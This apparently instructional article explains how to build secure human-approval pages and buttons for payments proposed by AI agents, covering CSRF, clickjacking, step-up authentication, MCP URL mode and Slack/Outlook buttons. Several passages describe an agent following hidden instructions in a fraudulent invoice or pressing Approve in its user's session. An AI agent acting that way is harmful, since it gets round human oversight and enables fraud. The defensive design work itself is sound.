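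SameSite also treats all of a company's subdomains as one site. If the approval server is at `approvals.company.example`, a request from `blog.company.example` counts as same-site, so the browser sends even `Strict` cookies with it. An attacker who breaks into the company's old blog, or takes over a subdomain the company has abandoned, could place the hidden form there.

### Anti-forgery tokens

The traditional defence against CSRF is an anti-forgery token. When Dana opens the approval page, the server puts an unpredictable value in a hidden field of the form and stores the same value with her session. Her browser returns the value when she presses Approve, and the server checks that it matches the stored one. The supplier's page can send a POST to the approval server, but browsers don't let one website read another's pages, so the supplier can't find out what to put in the field.

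The anti-forgery token serves a different purpose from the token in the approval link. The link's token is sent by email, so everyone with a copy of the message has it. The server creates the anti-forgery token only after Dana has signed in, and it works only in her session. OWASP says to keep it out of URLs because, like the link's token, it could leak through browser history and server logs.

The server must check that the token belongs to Dana's session as well as that it issued the token. Otherwise, a dishonest colleague could sign in to their own account, copy a valid token from their approval page and put it in a hidden form for Dana's browser to submit. The server would accept the token and treat the payment as approved by Dana.

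A server can tie a token to a session without storing each token. In OWASP's version, the server computes an HMAC over Dana's session ID and a random value, then puts the HMAC and the random value in the form. When the form comes back, the server checks the HMAC by recomputing it with the current session ID. A token from the colleague's session would fail because it was computed with a different session ID.

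Another method, called double submit, puts the same random value in a cookie and in the form, and the server checks that they match. The simplest version fails if an attacker controls another subdomain of the company's site, because one subdomain can set cookies for the others. The attacker could set a cookie in Dana's browser and put the same value in the forged form. Giving the cookie a name that begins with `__Host-` prevents this, because browsers don't let another subdomain set or overwrite such a cookie.

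Anti-forgery tokens don't usually protect a server that approves actions on GET requests. Servers commonly check tokens only on methods such as POST, because a GET shouldn't change anything. Developers also have to include the token in every form that matters, which Valsorda considers the method's main drawback. OWASP advises developers to use their web framework's built-in protection if it has any.

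### Checking where a request came from

The server can also check which site a request came from, because browsers include that site's address in the `Origin` header of a POST. Scripts on a web page can't change this header, so a request from the supplier's form would carry the supplier's own address. The server should accept only an exact match with the approval site's address, because a check for addresses that begin with `https://approvals.example` would also accept `https://approvals.example.attacker.com`.

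This check can conflict with the advice to hide an approval link by sending `Referrer-Policy: no-referrer`. Valsorda notes that this policy can make the browser send `Origin: null`. If Dana's approval page uses it, a strict server may reject her genuine approval. Accepting `null` would be unsafe because attackers can produce that value too. The `same-origin` policy avoids the problem by hiding the address from other sites while leaving `Origin` intact when Dana submits the form.

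Newer browsers also send `Sec-Fetch-Site`, one of the Fetch Metadata headers. Its value is `same-origin` for a request from the approval site, `same-site` for one from a related subdomain, and `cross-site` for one from anywhere else. The value `none` means the user started the request directly, for example from a bookmark. According to OWASP, all major browsers have supported these headers since March 2023.

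The server would check that Dana's approval is a POST marked `same-origin`. A request from the supplier's hidden form would be marked `cross-site`, so the server would refuse it even with a valid cookie. The sources disagree about `same-site` requests. MDN's sample code accepts them, OWASP accepts them only if the company trusts its other subdomains, and Valsorda rejects them by default. A payment server should reject them, since Dana has no reason to approve payments from the company blog.

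They also differ on requests without these headers. Valsorda accepts a request if both `Origin` and `Sec-Fetch-Site` are missing, because such a request can't have come from a modern browser and so can't be CSRF. For sensitive addresses, OWASP recommends refusing requests without Fetch Metadata. Valsorda's rule suits a website that is also used by programs other than browsers. In Dana's case only people should approve payments, so refusing is safer, although she would also be blocked if a proxy stripped the headers from her requests.

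Like the other defences, these checks usually let GET requests through. MDN's *Fetch metadata* points out that if a website refused every request from elsewhere, nobody could follow a link to it. A developer could refuse `cross-site` GET requests to the approval address alone, but Dana's click on the real link in her webmail would also count as `cross-site`. The server therefore can't use this header to tell her Approve link from the supplier's disguised copy. It has to show the payment on GET and record the decision only on POST.

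Servers that trust the network need extra care. Browsers send Fetch Metadata only to HTTPS addresses and to servers on the same computer, so an internal server on plain HTTP doesn't get it. The supplier can also use DNS rebinding, pointing its domain name first at its own server and then, while Dana has the page open, at the company's internal server. Her browser then treats the internal server as part of the supplier's website, so a request to it counts as `same-origin`.

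The browser wouldn't include Dana's cookie in that request, because it stored the cookie under the approval server's real name. A server that requires sign-in would refuse the request, but one that trusts the office network would accept it. Such a server should at least check the `Host` header, which would contain the supplier's domain name instead of its own.

### Clickjacking and scripts on the approval page

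A request from the real approval page passes all of these checks, even if Dana didn't mean to send it. In clickjacking, the attacker gets her to press the real button without knowing it. The supplier's website loads the approval page in an invisible frame placed over its own "Download invoice" button. When Dana clicks to download the invoice, she presses Approve instead. The server accepts the request because it comes from the approval site and includes a valid anti-forgery token.

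The approval server can forbid framing by sending the header `Content-Security-Policy: frame-ancestors 'none'`, and `X-Frame-Options: DENY` for older browsers. `Lax` and `Strict` cookies also help, because a browser normally doesn't send them when another site loads the page in a frame, so Dana would appear signed out. They don't help an internal server that has no sign-in.

Framing limits don't stop an attacker from using separate windows. The supplier could ask Dana to double-click in a small window that closes after the first click, so the second click lands on an approval page behind it. Keeping the Approve button inactive for a moment after the page comes into view makes this harder.

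An attacker who can run a script on the approval page can bypass all of these protections. This is called cross-site scripting, and it ranks first in MITRE's list. Approval pages for AI agents are particularly exposed because they often show text from outside the company. If a fraudulent invoice contains a script and the agent copies it into the payment description, a poorly built page might run it. The script could read the anti-forgery token and submit the approval as soon as Dana opened the page. The server must display such material as plain text, never as part of the page's code.

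An attacker can also exploit the approval page's own scripts. OWASP describes "client-side CSRF", in which a script takes the destination of a request from something the attacker controls, such as the part of the page's address after the `#`. The supplier could send Dana a link to the real approval page with an approval instruction in that part of the address. The page's script would add the anti-forgery token and send the request, and the server would treat it as normal. Developers can prevent this by hard-coding the destination in the script.

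For money transfers, OWASP suggests asking the user to authenticate again, in addition to these defences. If Dana's server required this for the $4,800 payment, a hidden form or a stolen click could only start the approval, and the payment would stay on hold until she authenticated.

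## Approval pages that require sign-in

If Dana has to sign in before the server accepts her decision, the link in her email doesn't need to authorize anything, so it doesn't have to stay secret. It can work like a link to a document in the company's files, which anyone can follow but only people with access can open. Signing in also lets the server identify which account made the decision.

Sign-in isn't enough, because a signed-in browser can still send forged or accidental requests. The server also has to save the exact payment details before asking Dana to approve it, check that she is allowed to decide on it, and release the payment only once.

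### The procedure

```text
When the agent proposes an action:
 1  action = tool name and all arguments, in a fixed format
 2  digest = SHA-256(action)
 3  save id, action, digest, requester, approvers, expiry, status "pending"
 4  email approvers: "A payment is waiting: https://approvals.example/requests/<id>"
```

GET /requests/<id>:
 5  user = signed-in user, or show the sign-in page and stop
 6  stop unless user is an approver for this request and is not the requester
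 7  show the saved action, with a form holding the digest and an anti-forgery token

POST /requests/<id>:
 8  user = signed-in user, or stop
 9  stop unless the anti-forgery token belongs to this session
10  stop unless user is an approver for this request and is not the requester
11  ask for fresh authentication unless the last one is recent and strong enough
12  UPDATE requests SET status = <decision>
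      WHERE id = <id> AND status = 'pending'
        AND expiry > now AND digest = <digest from the form>
13  stop unless line 12 changed exactly one row
14  log user, time, decision, digest and authentication method

When the log shows an approval:
15  stop unless SHA-256(saved action) equals the digest in the log
16  run the saved action, with id as the payment reference
```

Line 2 computes the action digest, a short fingerprint of the exact action and all its arguments. As with a signed link, the format in line 1 must stay the same so that the server can reproduce the digest later.

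The email in line 4 carries only the request's ID. Someone who guesses or finds the ID gets a sign-in page. The email can also name the supplier and the amount, which helps Dana decide how urgent the request is, but then everyone who receives a copy can read those details.

Line 7 shows the saved action because that is what line 16 will run. This follows the "What You See Is What You Sign" principle in OWASP's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet*, which requires that users can identify and acknowledge the significant data in a transaction. For Dana, that means the payee, the account number and the $4,800. The agent's summary can't replace these details, because an agent that has followed hidden instructions in an invoice might describe the payment wrongly. Veryfront, an agent platform, allows an email link to an approval page, and its manual page *Human approval for agent tools* recommends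 showing the tool, the reason, the important arguments and how much the approval covers.

Line 10 repeats line 6 because things can change while the page is open. If Dana moves to another department at noon, a form she opened that morning should no longer work.

### Releasing the payment once

Line 12 checks the request and changes its status in a single database command. If the server did these in separate steps, it could read the status as "pending" for two requests arriving 20 milliseconds apart, mark the payment "approved" twice and trigger two transfers, so the supplier would get $9,600. With a single command, the database handles the two updates one after the other. By the time the second runs, the status is no longer "pending", so it changes no rows and line 13 stops the second request.

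The server should save the log entry (line 14) and the new status in one database transaction. Otherwise, a crash between the two writes could leave an approved payment with no record of who approved it.

A crash during line 16 is harder to handle, because the server may not know whether the bank received the instruction. If the bank refuses a second payment with the same reference, the server can safely try again. Otherwise, the server should leave the payment on hold until someone checks the account.

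### Dana's payment, line by line

| What happens | What the server does | Line that prevents harm |
|---|---|---|
| A mail scanner opens the link | Shows the sign-in page | 5 |
| Dana forwards the email, and the purchasing manager signs in and opens the link | Refuses, because he is not an approver | 6 |
| The supplier's website makes Dana's browser submit a hidden form | Refuses, because the form has no valid anti-forgery token | 9 |
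| Dana double-clicks Approve | Accepts the first press and ignores the second | 13 |
| After the approval, the agent asks to pay a different account | Pays the account it saved | 16 |
| After the approval, someone edits the saved account number | Stops, because the digest no longer matches | 15 |

A scanner that runs scripts and presses buttons never reaches the Approve button, and neither does one that only fetches pages. The 13 people who could have approved Dana's payment through the shared mailbox and the ticketing system can still read the message, but line 6 stops them from approving it. This protection fails if Dana's assistant knows her password and can complete her second login step.

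The payment could also change while Dana is looking at it. If the agent corrected the invoice from $4,800 to $8,400 at 10:49, the form on her screen would still hold the old digest. When she pressed Approve at 10:50, line 12 would match no row, and the server should show her the new amount.

The check in line 15 assumes that whoever edits the saved payment can't also edit the log. The log should therefore be in a system that neither the agent nor its developers can change. A stronger defence is a signature over the action from a device that Dana controls.

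### Separating the requester from the approver

A sign-in check that confirms only that the user is an approver would let Dana approve a payment she had requested herself. The code-hosting company GitHub once let listed reviewers approve software releases they had started themselves, according to its *Actions* (2023). GitHub then added a setting to prevent this. The setting is optional, and GitHub's *Deployments and environments* explains that a release needs approval from only one of up to six listed people or teams.

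With an AI agent, the developer also has to decide who counts as the requester. In line 3, the server should save the account of the person the agent is acting for. If it saved only the agent's own account, a clerk who was also an approver could tell the agent to pay an invoice and then approve the payment, because the requester and approver accounts would be different. If the agent starts by itself when an invoice arrives, the server could instead save the account of the person who entered the supplier's bank details.

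This is difficult if the agent uses a person's account. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025), warns that agents' actions often look the same as their users' own. It recommends "on-behalf-of" arrangements, in which the agent proves what it may do while remaining identifiable as separate from the user. If Dana's agent worked through her account, the server would treat every payment the agent proposed as her own request and refuse to let her approve it.

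An agent that operates Dana's web browser is more dangerous because it could open the approval page in her signed-in session and press the button. The request would have her cookie and a valid anti-forgery token. Keeping the agent in a separate browser profile prevents this. The fresh authentication in line 11 also prevents this if it requires something the agent doesn't have, such as Dana's fingerprint.

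### Asking for fresh authentication

People often stay signed in all day, so a valid session may show only that Dana was at her computer that morning. Banks faced the same problem with online transfers. According to SecuRing's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet*, financial systems authorise each transaction individually to prevent unauthorised transfers after attacks such as phishing, malware and session hijacking. Line 11 does something similar through step-up authentication, which requires fresh, stronger proof of identity for one risky action.

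Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (RFC 9470), define a standard way to ask for it. It applies to systems in which an app sends an access token, a credential issued by a separate sign-in service, with each request. Suppose Dana signed in with her password at 8:55 and presses Approve at 10:50. Her sign-in is 6,900 seconds old, and the company allows 300 seconds for payments:

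1. The approval page sends her decision with her current access token.
2. The server finds that her sign-in is too old and too weak. It refuses the request and states what it needs.
3. The page sends her browser to the sign-in service with those requirements.
4. Dana confirms her identity with a security key at 10:51, and the service issues a new token that records the time and the method.
5. The page sends her decision again with the new token.
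6. The server checks the time and method, then continues to line 12.

The refusal in step 2 might look like this:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_user_authentication",
  acr_values="security-key", max_age="300"
```

The `max_age` value is the maximum number of seconds allowed since Dana last responded to a sign-in prompt. Renewing a token doesn't change its recorded sign-in time, so an app that keeps her session open all day can't make the sign-in look recent. The `acr_values` entry names an acceptable kind of authentication. The standard doesn't rank methods or define "security-key", so the company and its sign-in service must agree on what the label means.

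If Dana has no security key, the sign-in service should return an error. If it issued another ordinary token, the server would refuse that one too, and the page could keep sending her back to sign in.

Bertocci and Campbell warn that the refusal can also show an attacker which users are worth targeting, if the server asks some for stronger authentication than others. The server can reduce the risk by checking that the token is valid before it reveals any requirements.

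A fresh sign-in doesn't show that Dana agreed to this payment. Until the 300 seconds run out, the same token would also satisfy line 11 for a different payment. A shorter limit reduces this risk (Bertocci and Campbell use five seconds in one example), but only a proof tied to the action removes it.

### URL mode in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, includes a way for developers to send users to a web page. In MCP, the "client" is the program the person uses to work with the agent, and the "server" provides tools, such as one that makes payments. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), part of the version dated 28 July 2026, specifies how a server can ask the user for something during a tool call.

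In form mode, the user's answer passes through the client. In URL mode, the server sends the user to a web page, and the client doesn't see what the user enters there. The specification requires URL mode for passwords, payment credentials and other secrets.

The client must show the whole URL and get the user's consent before opening it. It must not fetch the page or any information about it beforehand, which rules out the link previews that can trigger an approval link. But this rule doesn't apply to Slack or mail scanners, so fetching the URL still needs to be harmless in case someone copies it into a message. The specification also forbids servers from providing a URL that is already authenticated to access a protected resource, because a malicious client could use it to impersonate the user.

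If the user agrees to open the page, the client returns `accept`, which means only that the user consented to the interaction. A developer who treated it as approval of the payment could release the money before Dana had read the page. To learn the outcome, the client sends its original request again, and the server checks whether the user has finished. The current version of the protocol removed a message that notified the client when the interaction was complete (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

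The server must also verify who opens the URL. The specification describes an attack that this check prevents. Alice starts connecting an outside account to a service, gets a link, and tricks Bob, another user of the service, into opening it. Bob completes the process, thinking he is connecting his own account, but the server saves his credentials under Alice's name, which gives her access to his outside account.

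To prevent this, the server must ensure that the person who completes the process is the one who started it. It can do this by comparing the user ID from the client's authorisation with the user ID in the browser's session. In the attack, the authorisation would have Alice's ID and the session would have Bob's, so the server would stop before asking Bob for anything.

An approval page needs the same kind of comparison, but often with a different person. MCP's rule checks that the user signed in to the browser is the one whose agent triggered the request. If a clerk's agent proposes the $4,800 payment, a server applying this rule to the approval page would accept the clerk and refuse Dana. The server has to compare the signed-in user with the approver saved in line 3 instead. The clerk could confirm the payment details through URL mode, while Dana receives a separate request to approve the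 payment.

### How four products handle the link

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, has documented both a safe and an unsafe design. CodePipeline, its service for releasing software, can pause before a release and email an approver. According to AWS's *Approve or reject an approval action in CodePipeline*, the approver follows the link, signs in to the AWS console, reviews the release, then chooses Approve or Reject and presses Submit. If nobody responds within seven days, the release fails.

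CodePipeline's approval link contains a token, as shown in AWS's *JSON data format for manual approval notifications in CodePipeline*, but the token only identifies the open request. The decision is a POST request signed with the user's credentials, according to AWS's *PutApprovalResult*. AWS returns an error if someone has already decided or the approval request has expired.

Receiving the message does not give someone the right to approve. AWS's *Grant approval permissions to an IAM user in CodePipeline* shows how to limit that right to one approval step in one pipeline. AWS also offers a ready-made permission that is easier to assign but covers every pipeline in the account. In Dana's company, using it would be like letting every approver approve any payment.

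AWS's *Deploying a workflow that waits for human approval in Step Functions*, a tutorial for another of its services, uses the unsafe design. The email contains an Approve URL and a Reject URL. The sample code sets the method to GET and the authorisation type to `NONE`, so any program that opens the Approve URL approves the task. The code redirects the browser to the AWS console only after the approval. The email identifies the task only by its run name, so Dana wouldn't see a supplier or an amount.

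The tutorial's log is also misleading, because the result reads "Task approved by" followed by the email address the developer entered during setup, no matter who opened the link. The code also writes the full Approve URL to a log before it sends the email, so anyone who can read that log in time can approve the task.

Other AWS samples work similarly. Kehoe's *Using callback URLs for approval emails with AWS Step Functions* describes one-time links that accept GET or POST, with the approver's name taken from the workflow's input. Serverless Land's sample project *Human in the Loop (AWS CDK)* offers "one-click email approve/reject links". These are examples for developers to adapt, but a developer who copied one for payments would inherit its weaknesses.

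Developers also remove sign-in where it already exists. Nordcloud's *AWS CodePipeline Approval Stage Without Login in AWS Console* (2022), a consultancy's guide, replaces CodePipeline's normal link with Accept and Reject URLs so that managers who are away can approve releases without logging in. A program with permission to approve submits the decision for whoever opens the URL, so AWS can identify the program but not the manager. The links expire after an hour, and in the sample code, opening an expired Accept link rejects the release.

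In Jira Service Management, an administrator can require sign-in for the approval buttons in emails or remove the buttons. Atlassian's *Approve and Decline buttons missing from Jira Service Management approvals notification* lists these settings, which earlier served as a workaround for false approvals by scanners. The guide doesn't mention a confirmation page for someone who is already signed in when they click a button. If there is none, software running in that person's browser could approve or decline a request by opening the link. Removing the buttons is closer to the procedure above, because no link in the email can then approve or decline the request.

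A Jira bug report shows that the identity check also needs a clear error message. Atlassian found that if someone pressed Approve while signed in to an account other than the approver's, Jira could show the request without recording a decision or displaying an error. This is most likely when a person has two accounts whose mail goes to one inbox. Jira correctly recorded no approval, but the person could leave thinking they had approved the request. Line 6 should show users which account they are signed in to, with a message that it can't approve the request.

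Google Security Operations, a platform for responding to cyberattacks, lets people without access to it approve actions through links. Google Cloud's *Assign approval links in actions* gives the example of a security contractor who wants to quarantine an infected computer at a customer's company and emails the customer's IT manager for approval. The deadline for responding is optional. The links are "fully portable", so the contractor can also send them through Slack or by text message. It is unclear from the guide whether opening a link records the decision immediately or first shows a confirmation page. If it records the decision immediately, Slack could approve the quarantine by loading the link to generate a preview.

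| Product and setting | What the message leads to | Sign-in before the decision | Can someone with a copy of the message decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CodePipeline | A review page | Yes | Only if their account has permission |
| AWS Step Functions tutorial | An immediate decision | No | Yes |
| Jira, buttons require sign-in | Sign-in if needed, then the decision | Yes | No, unless they can sign in as an approver |
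| Jira, no buttons | The request, where the approver decides | Yes | No, unless they can sign in as an approver |
| Google Security Operations | Approve and Decline links | No account needed | Apparently yes |

### Approvers from outside the company

As Google's example shows, the right person to approve an action may have no account, which is a practical objection to requiring sign-in. Suppose Dana's company also needs its accountant, who works for another firm, to approve payments. Buying the accountant a full licence for the agent platform would be expensive, and she could easily forget a separate password if she used it twice a year.

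The platform could offer a limited account that can only view and answer approval requests. According to Atlassian's *Automation rule doesn't fire when issues are approved/declined via email button*, Jira allows something similar, since people without a licence can approve requests, including customers with access only to its portal. The company has to confirm the accountant's identity when it creates her account, and close the account when she stops working for it.

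The accountant could also sign in through her own firm, which is called federation. Dana's company would trust the firm's sign-in service to identify her, so she wouldn't need another password. This takes some setup, and Dana's company would depend on the firm to disable her account if she left. South notes that current methods for authorising agents work well within one organisation but may fall short across several. The company should therefore save the accountant's exact identity as the approver, rather than accept anyone who signs in through her firm.

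For an approver who responds only once, the server could text a code to a phone number the company has already confirmed. The number must not come from the invoice or the agent, because a fraudulent supplier could provide its own. Entering the code shows that someone has access to the phone, which is weaker evidence than a good sign-in but stronger than having the link.

If none of these is practical, someone inside the company can record the outsider's decision. Dana could call the accountant on a known number, then sign in and approve the payment with a note about the call. The log would correctly show that Dana made the entry. This works for a few payments a month but would be slow for hundreds.

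Google's quarantine example may not need sign-in, because the contractor can reconnect a computer that was quarantined by mistake. For a payment, the company could give outsiders a link that can only put the payment on hold. Someone who misused the link could delay the supplier's $4,800 but couldn't release it.

### Phishing, stolen sessions and inattention

Requiring sign-in makes phishing more useful to an attacker, who can send Dana an imitation of the usual message that links to a copy of the company's sign-in page. When she enters her password and a code from her phone, the fake page passes them to the real server, and the attacker gets a session in her name. If the attacker then opens the real approval page and presses Approve, the request passes every check in the procedure. Step-up authentication may not help, because the fake page can ask for a second code and pass that on too.

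Dana can avoid the fake page by opening the list of pending approvals from a bookmark, and leaving links out of approval messages would encourage this. MCP clients must show the full URL before opening it and should highlight the domain, but email programs often hide the URL behind a button. Some sign-in methods work only on the genuine website, so a fake page can't relay the sign-in to it.

An attacker can also skip the fake page and steal Dana's session cookie with malware. With the cookie, the attacker can load the approval page and get a valid anti-forgery token, but line 11 blocks the payment unless Dana authenticated within the last 300 seconds. If the malware stays on her computer, it can wait until she authenticates, or show her one payment while approving another. OWASP therefore warns developers that they can't assume the user's computer is secure, and recommends a separate component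 for checking the transaction.

None of these checks can make Dana read the page. South warns that as agents spread, people will face thousands of authorisation requests and start approving them by reflex. If Dana approves 40 genuine invoices in a morning, she may approve a fraudulent one just as quickly, and the log will show a correct digest and a strong sign-in for all 41.

Asking Dana less often would give her more time for each decision. Veryfront recommends leaving approval off for low-risk agents that only read information, and lets users choose "Always approve" for matching tool calls. For payments, that option would be risky if a different payee or amount still counted as a match. The company could instead let the agent pay known suppliers up to a fixed sum and ask Dana about new payees and changed bank details. But an attacker who took control of the agent could then pay any of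 those suppliers up to that limit without approval.

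## Approve buttons inside chat and mail clients

Dana is usually signed in to Slack and Outlook already, so the approval server can rely on those accounts instead of asking her to sign in to another website. Both programs can show a native Approve button. When Dana presses it, the platform sends the approval server a request that identifies her account, with proof of where the request came from. The message contains no URL that approves the payment when opened, so mail scanners and link previews can't trigger the approval.

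An approval link can look just like a native button. Elastic's approval step can post a request in Slack with one-click links that work without signing in to Kibana, Elastic's interface. n8n's default buttons in Slack are also links. Pressing a button is the easiest way to tell, because a link opens a page in the browser, while a native button works inside Slack.

### What Slack sends to the server

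Suppose the approval server sends Dana a direct message in Slack at 10:41, with the payment details and two native buttons. The developer has given each button a `value`, which Slack sends back when someone presses it. Dana presses Approve at 10:50, and Slack sends a POST request to an address that the developer registered in advance. In simplified form, based on Slack's own examples, it contains:

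```json
{
  "type": "block_actions",
  "team": {"id": "T01COMPANY"},
  "user": {"id": "U01DANA"},
  "channel": {"id": "D01DANA"},
  "message": {"ts": "1791366060.000200"},
  "actions": [{"type": "button", "action_id": "approve",
               "value": "4821", "action_ts": "1791366600.840180"}]
}
```

The `user` entry identifies Dana's account, `value` identifies the payment, and `message` and `channel` show which message she was looking at. But anyone who knows the registered address could send the same text, so the server needs proof that it came from Slack.

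Slack and the approval server share a signing secret, which Slack creates for each app. Slack's documentation explains how to check a request with it (lines 1 to 4 below). The developer has to add the rest:

```text
1  read the raw body and the time in X-Slack-Request-Timestamp
2  stop if that time is more than 5 minutes from the server's clock
3  expected = "v0=" + HMAC-SHA256(signing secret, "v0:" + time + ":" + raw body)
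4  stop unless expected equals X-Slack-Signature
5  stop unless the team, channel and message match the saved request
6  stop unless user.id is on the approver list for request 4821
7  record the decision if the request is still pending
8  reply "200 OK", then make the payment
```

The raw body is the text exactly as it arrived. If the server parsed it and turned it back into text before line 3, a small change in spacing could make a genuine signature fail the check. As with signed links, line 4 should use a comparison function that takes the same time however many characters match.

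The signature covers the user ID, the payment number and the time, so a colleague who intercepted the request couldn't change `U01DANA` or the other two values without invalidating the signature. If someone copied the whole request and sent it again at 10:56, line 2 would reject it. A copy sent at 10:53 would pass both checks, so the server also needs line 7 to prevent a second payment.

Slack's requests can also contain a `token` from an older verification method. Slack has deprecated it and strongly recommends using only the signing secret. The token doesn't depend on the contents of the request, so checking it wouldn't show that someone had changed the user ID.

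According to Slack, the server must reply within three seconds, or the person who pressed the button sees an error message. If the server waited for the bank before replying, Dana might see an error even though the payment had gone through. She might then press Approve again, which line 7 makes harmless. Slack's request may include an address the server can use to post up to five messages to the conversation within 30 minutes, for example to confirm the payment.

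### n8n's approvals in Slack

In 2026, n8n was gradually releasing a preview feature that replaces its link buttons in Slack with native ones. Its documentation compares the two:

| | Link buttons (default) | Approvals in Slack |
|---|---|---|
| Where the approver decides | On a page in the browser | Inside Slack |
| Who can respond | Anyone with the link | The listed approvers, or anyone who can see the message if the list is empty |
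| What n8n records | The decision and the time | Also the responder's ID, name, username and email, and the channel and message |
| What n8n checks | That nobody has altered the link | That the request came from Slack and the responder is on the approver list |

If someone outside the approver list presses a button, they get a private notice and the workflow keeps waiting. But a developer who leaves the list empty turns this check off. If the list were empty and the platform posted Dana's request in a finance channel with 30 members, any of them could approve the payment. The log would correctly record who approved it, but the payment would already have gone out.

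The approver list doesn't control who can read the request, so n8n recommends a private channel or a direct message for sensitive approvals. n8n also needs the signing secret. Without it, the buttons appear but pressing them doesn't resume the workflow, which is safe but confusing for Dana.

n8n goes back to link buttons if the feature isn't available on the company's server, if the developer turns off "Capture Who Responded", or if the request asks for free text or a custom form. A workflow that was safe on one server could therefore send links after someone copies it to another. The developer can guard against this by checking that the result includes a responder with an approved ID, and holding the payment if it doesn't.

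Zapier, an automation service, also lets developers choose which Slack users can respond, and it returns the responder's ID. Chat SDK, a toolkit for building chatbots, has a setting for approvers, but it waits indefinitely for an answer unless the developer sets a time limit.

### Outlook's actionable messages

Outlook's equivalent is the actionable message, an email containing a card with text and buttons. According to Microsoft's *Security requirements for actionable messages in Office 365*, the sending service must register with Microsoft and prove that it sent the email, which it can do by signing the card. The signature covers the recipients, the time and the card's contents, so anyone who changes the $4,800 before the email reaches Dana invalidates the signature.

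When Dana presses Approve, Microsoft sends a POST request with a bearer token, a signed set of statements about the request. In the system that guide describes, `sub` identifies the person who pressed the button, `sender` the address that sent the message, and `aud` the service that should receive the token. If the approval server didn't check `aud`, another service that had received a token from one of Dana's clicks could reuse it to pose as her.

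The `sender` check prevents an attack similar to the forged requests that websites can send through Dana's browser. Suppose a supplier managed to register with Microsoft and emailed Dana a card whose "View invoice" button sent an approval to her company's server. Microsoft's token would correctly name Dana, because she pressed the button, but `sender` would contain the supplier's address.

In 2026, Microsoft replaced this token with one from Entra, its sign-in system for organisations. ServiceNow's *Update Outlook Actionable Messages authentication to Microsoft Entra ID*, updated in March, said the old tokens would stop working on 31 March. Microsoft's *Retirement of external access token for actionable messages* gave the date as 15 May and said the phase-out would finish by 8 June.

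The change also affects how developers should write approver lists. The old token for actionable emails identified the user by email address. Microsoft tells developers never to use an email address in an Entra token to decide what someone may access, because addresses aren't unique and administrators, or sometimes users, can control them. It also advises against the sign-in name, which often changes. The approver list should therefore contain the account's object ID, which Entra puts in the token as `oid`.

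The `expectedActors` setting lists the email addresses of people who may use the card. Microsoft's *Designing Outlook Actionable Message cards with the Adaptive Card format* explains its purpose as choosing which address the server receives when a user has several. The server should still check the account rather than rely on this setting as an approver list.

### Forwarded cards and fallback links

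When someone forwards an actionable message, Outlook removes the card and sends only the ordinary HTML text, according to Microsoft's design guide. If Dana forwards the request to the purchasing manager, he should see the text without an Approve button. Group and shared mailboxes don't support actionable messages either, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions for Actionable Messages*, so the company can't use one to let everyone who reads `payments@` approve the payment.

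PowerSchmiede089 (2024), in *Outlook actionable messages (adaptive cards) and delegated access for another users inbox*, reported that a forwarded message arrived empty, and that Outlook displayed an error about the card's signature when someone with delegated access to a mailbox pressed a button there. The post also quotes a 2018 blog claiming that people could forward actionable messages and the new recipient could respond. Nobody replied to settle the question, so the server should check who pressed the button whether or not Outlook removes the card.

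Developers include ordinary HTML text for email programs that can't show the card. This text needs care because it goes to everyone who receives a copy, and mail scanners can read it. A sample in MSDN Magazine (2017) contains a link labelled "approve" that leads to a page for viewing an expense report. That is safe if the page requires a sign-in and a button press. If opening the link approved the payment, a scanner could approve it before Dana saw the card.

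People will need this fallback fairly often. Microsoft's *Actionable messages in Outlook and Office 365 Groups* lists Outlook on the web, on Mac and on phones as supported, but not Outlook in a phone's web browser or mail on a company's own Exchange server. Security filters can also break the cards. Mimecast changes emails in ways that stop the cards working. Microsoft's *Issues with flow approval emails in Outlook Desktop and Web* describes a card that failed its signature check because it arrived 70 minutes after the service signed it.

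Outlook can also send a POST when Dana only opens the message. Developers can set this up with `autoInvokeAction` to fetch an up-to-date card, such as one showing that someone has already rejected the payment. If a developer gave this setting the same address as the Approve button, Dana could approve the payment just by opening the email.

Microsoft still supports actionable messages. Its *Outlook Actionable Messages onboarding portal refresh* announced a new registration site with no change to how existing messages work. According to Microsoft's *Exchange Online Moderation approval requests via Actionable Messages* (2025), the company was also bringing actionable messages to Exchange's moderation requests in March 2026. In these requests, a moderator approves or rejects an email before it reaches its recipients.

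### Teams and Gmail

Teams uses the same card format, Adaptive Cards. Microsoft's *Get started with actionable messages in Office 365* describes a newer button, `Action.Execute`, which works in both Teams and Outlook and sends each press to a bot. It replaces the older `Action.Http` button from version 1.4 of the format, so developers have to switch when they update their cards.

When someone presses a button in Teams, the bot's server receives a request with a token from Microsoft's bot service. The token shows that the request came from Microsoft and was meant for this bot, and the request identifies the account that pressed the button. Unlike Slack's signature, the token doesn't cover the contents of the request, so the server relies on HTTPS to protect them in transit. If a forwarded copy of the card still had a working button and a colleague who wasn't on the approver list pressed it,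 the request would identify the colleague's account and the server would reject it.

Gmail's in-message actions provide weaker evidence. Google still publishes instructions for them and requires each button's address to use HTTPS. Each request carries a bearer token proving that it came from Google, but Google only encourages services to check the token. It also encourages them to put a limited-use token in the address to prevent replays.

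Proof that a request came from Google doesn't show that Dana pressed the button. The token in the address can connect the request to the email sent to her, but as with an approval link, anyone with a copy of the token might be able to use it. If forwarding the email preserved the button, the server might not be able to tell whether Dana or the new recipient pressed it. If the server also skipped the optional check that the request came from Google, any program that copied the address could send the approval. For the $4,800 payment, a Gmail button should only open a page where Dana signs in to decide.

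### Sessions, secrets and the text on the card

A native button is only as secure as the account behind it. If Dana leaves her laptop unlocked with Slack open, a colleague can press Approve and the server will receive a validly signed request with her ID. An attacker who steals her Slack session can do the same from another computer. The request shows when someone pressed the button but not when Dana last signed in, so a button press can't replace step-up authentication.

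Outlook can partly solve this. According to Microsoft's *Link Azure Active Directory identity with your own identity provider (Preview)*, the server can refuse an `Action.Http` request and have Outlook ask the user to sign in to the company's own service. This is meant for linking two accounts. Once they are linked, requests can go through without another prompt, so the server would have to request a new sign-in for each payment. In Slack, the company could use native buttons for small payments and send Dana to an approval page for large ones.

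An agent that controls Dana's browser or desktop could press the button as her. An agent with its own Microsoft account is easier to detect, because software can check whether Entra issued a token to an agent's user account. A server that receives this information can refuse the approval. Keeping agents off the approver list would also work, as long as they don't use a person's account.

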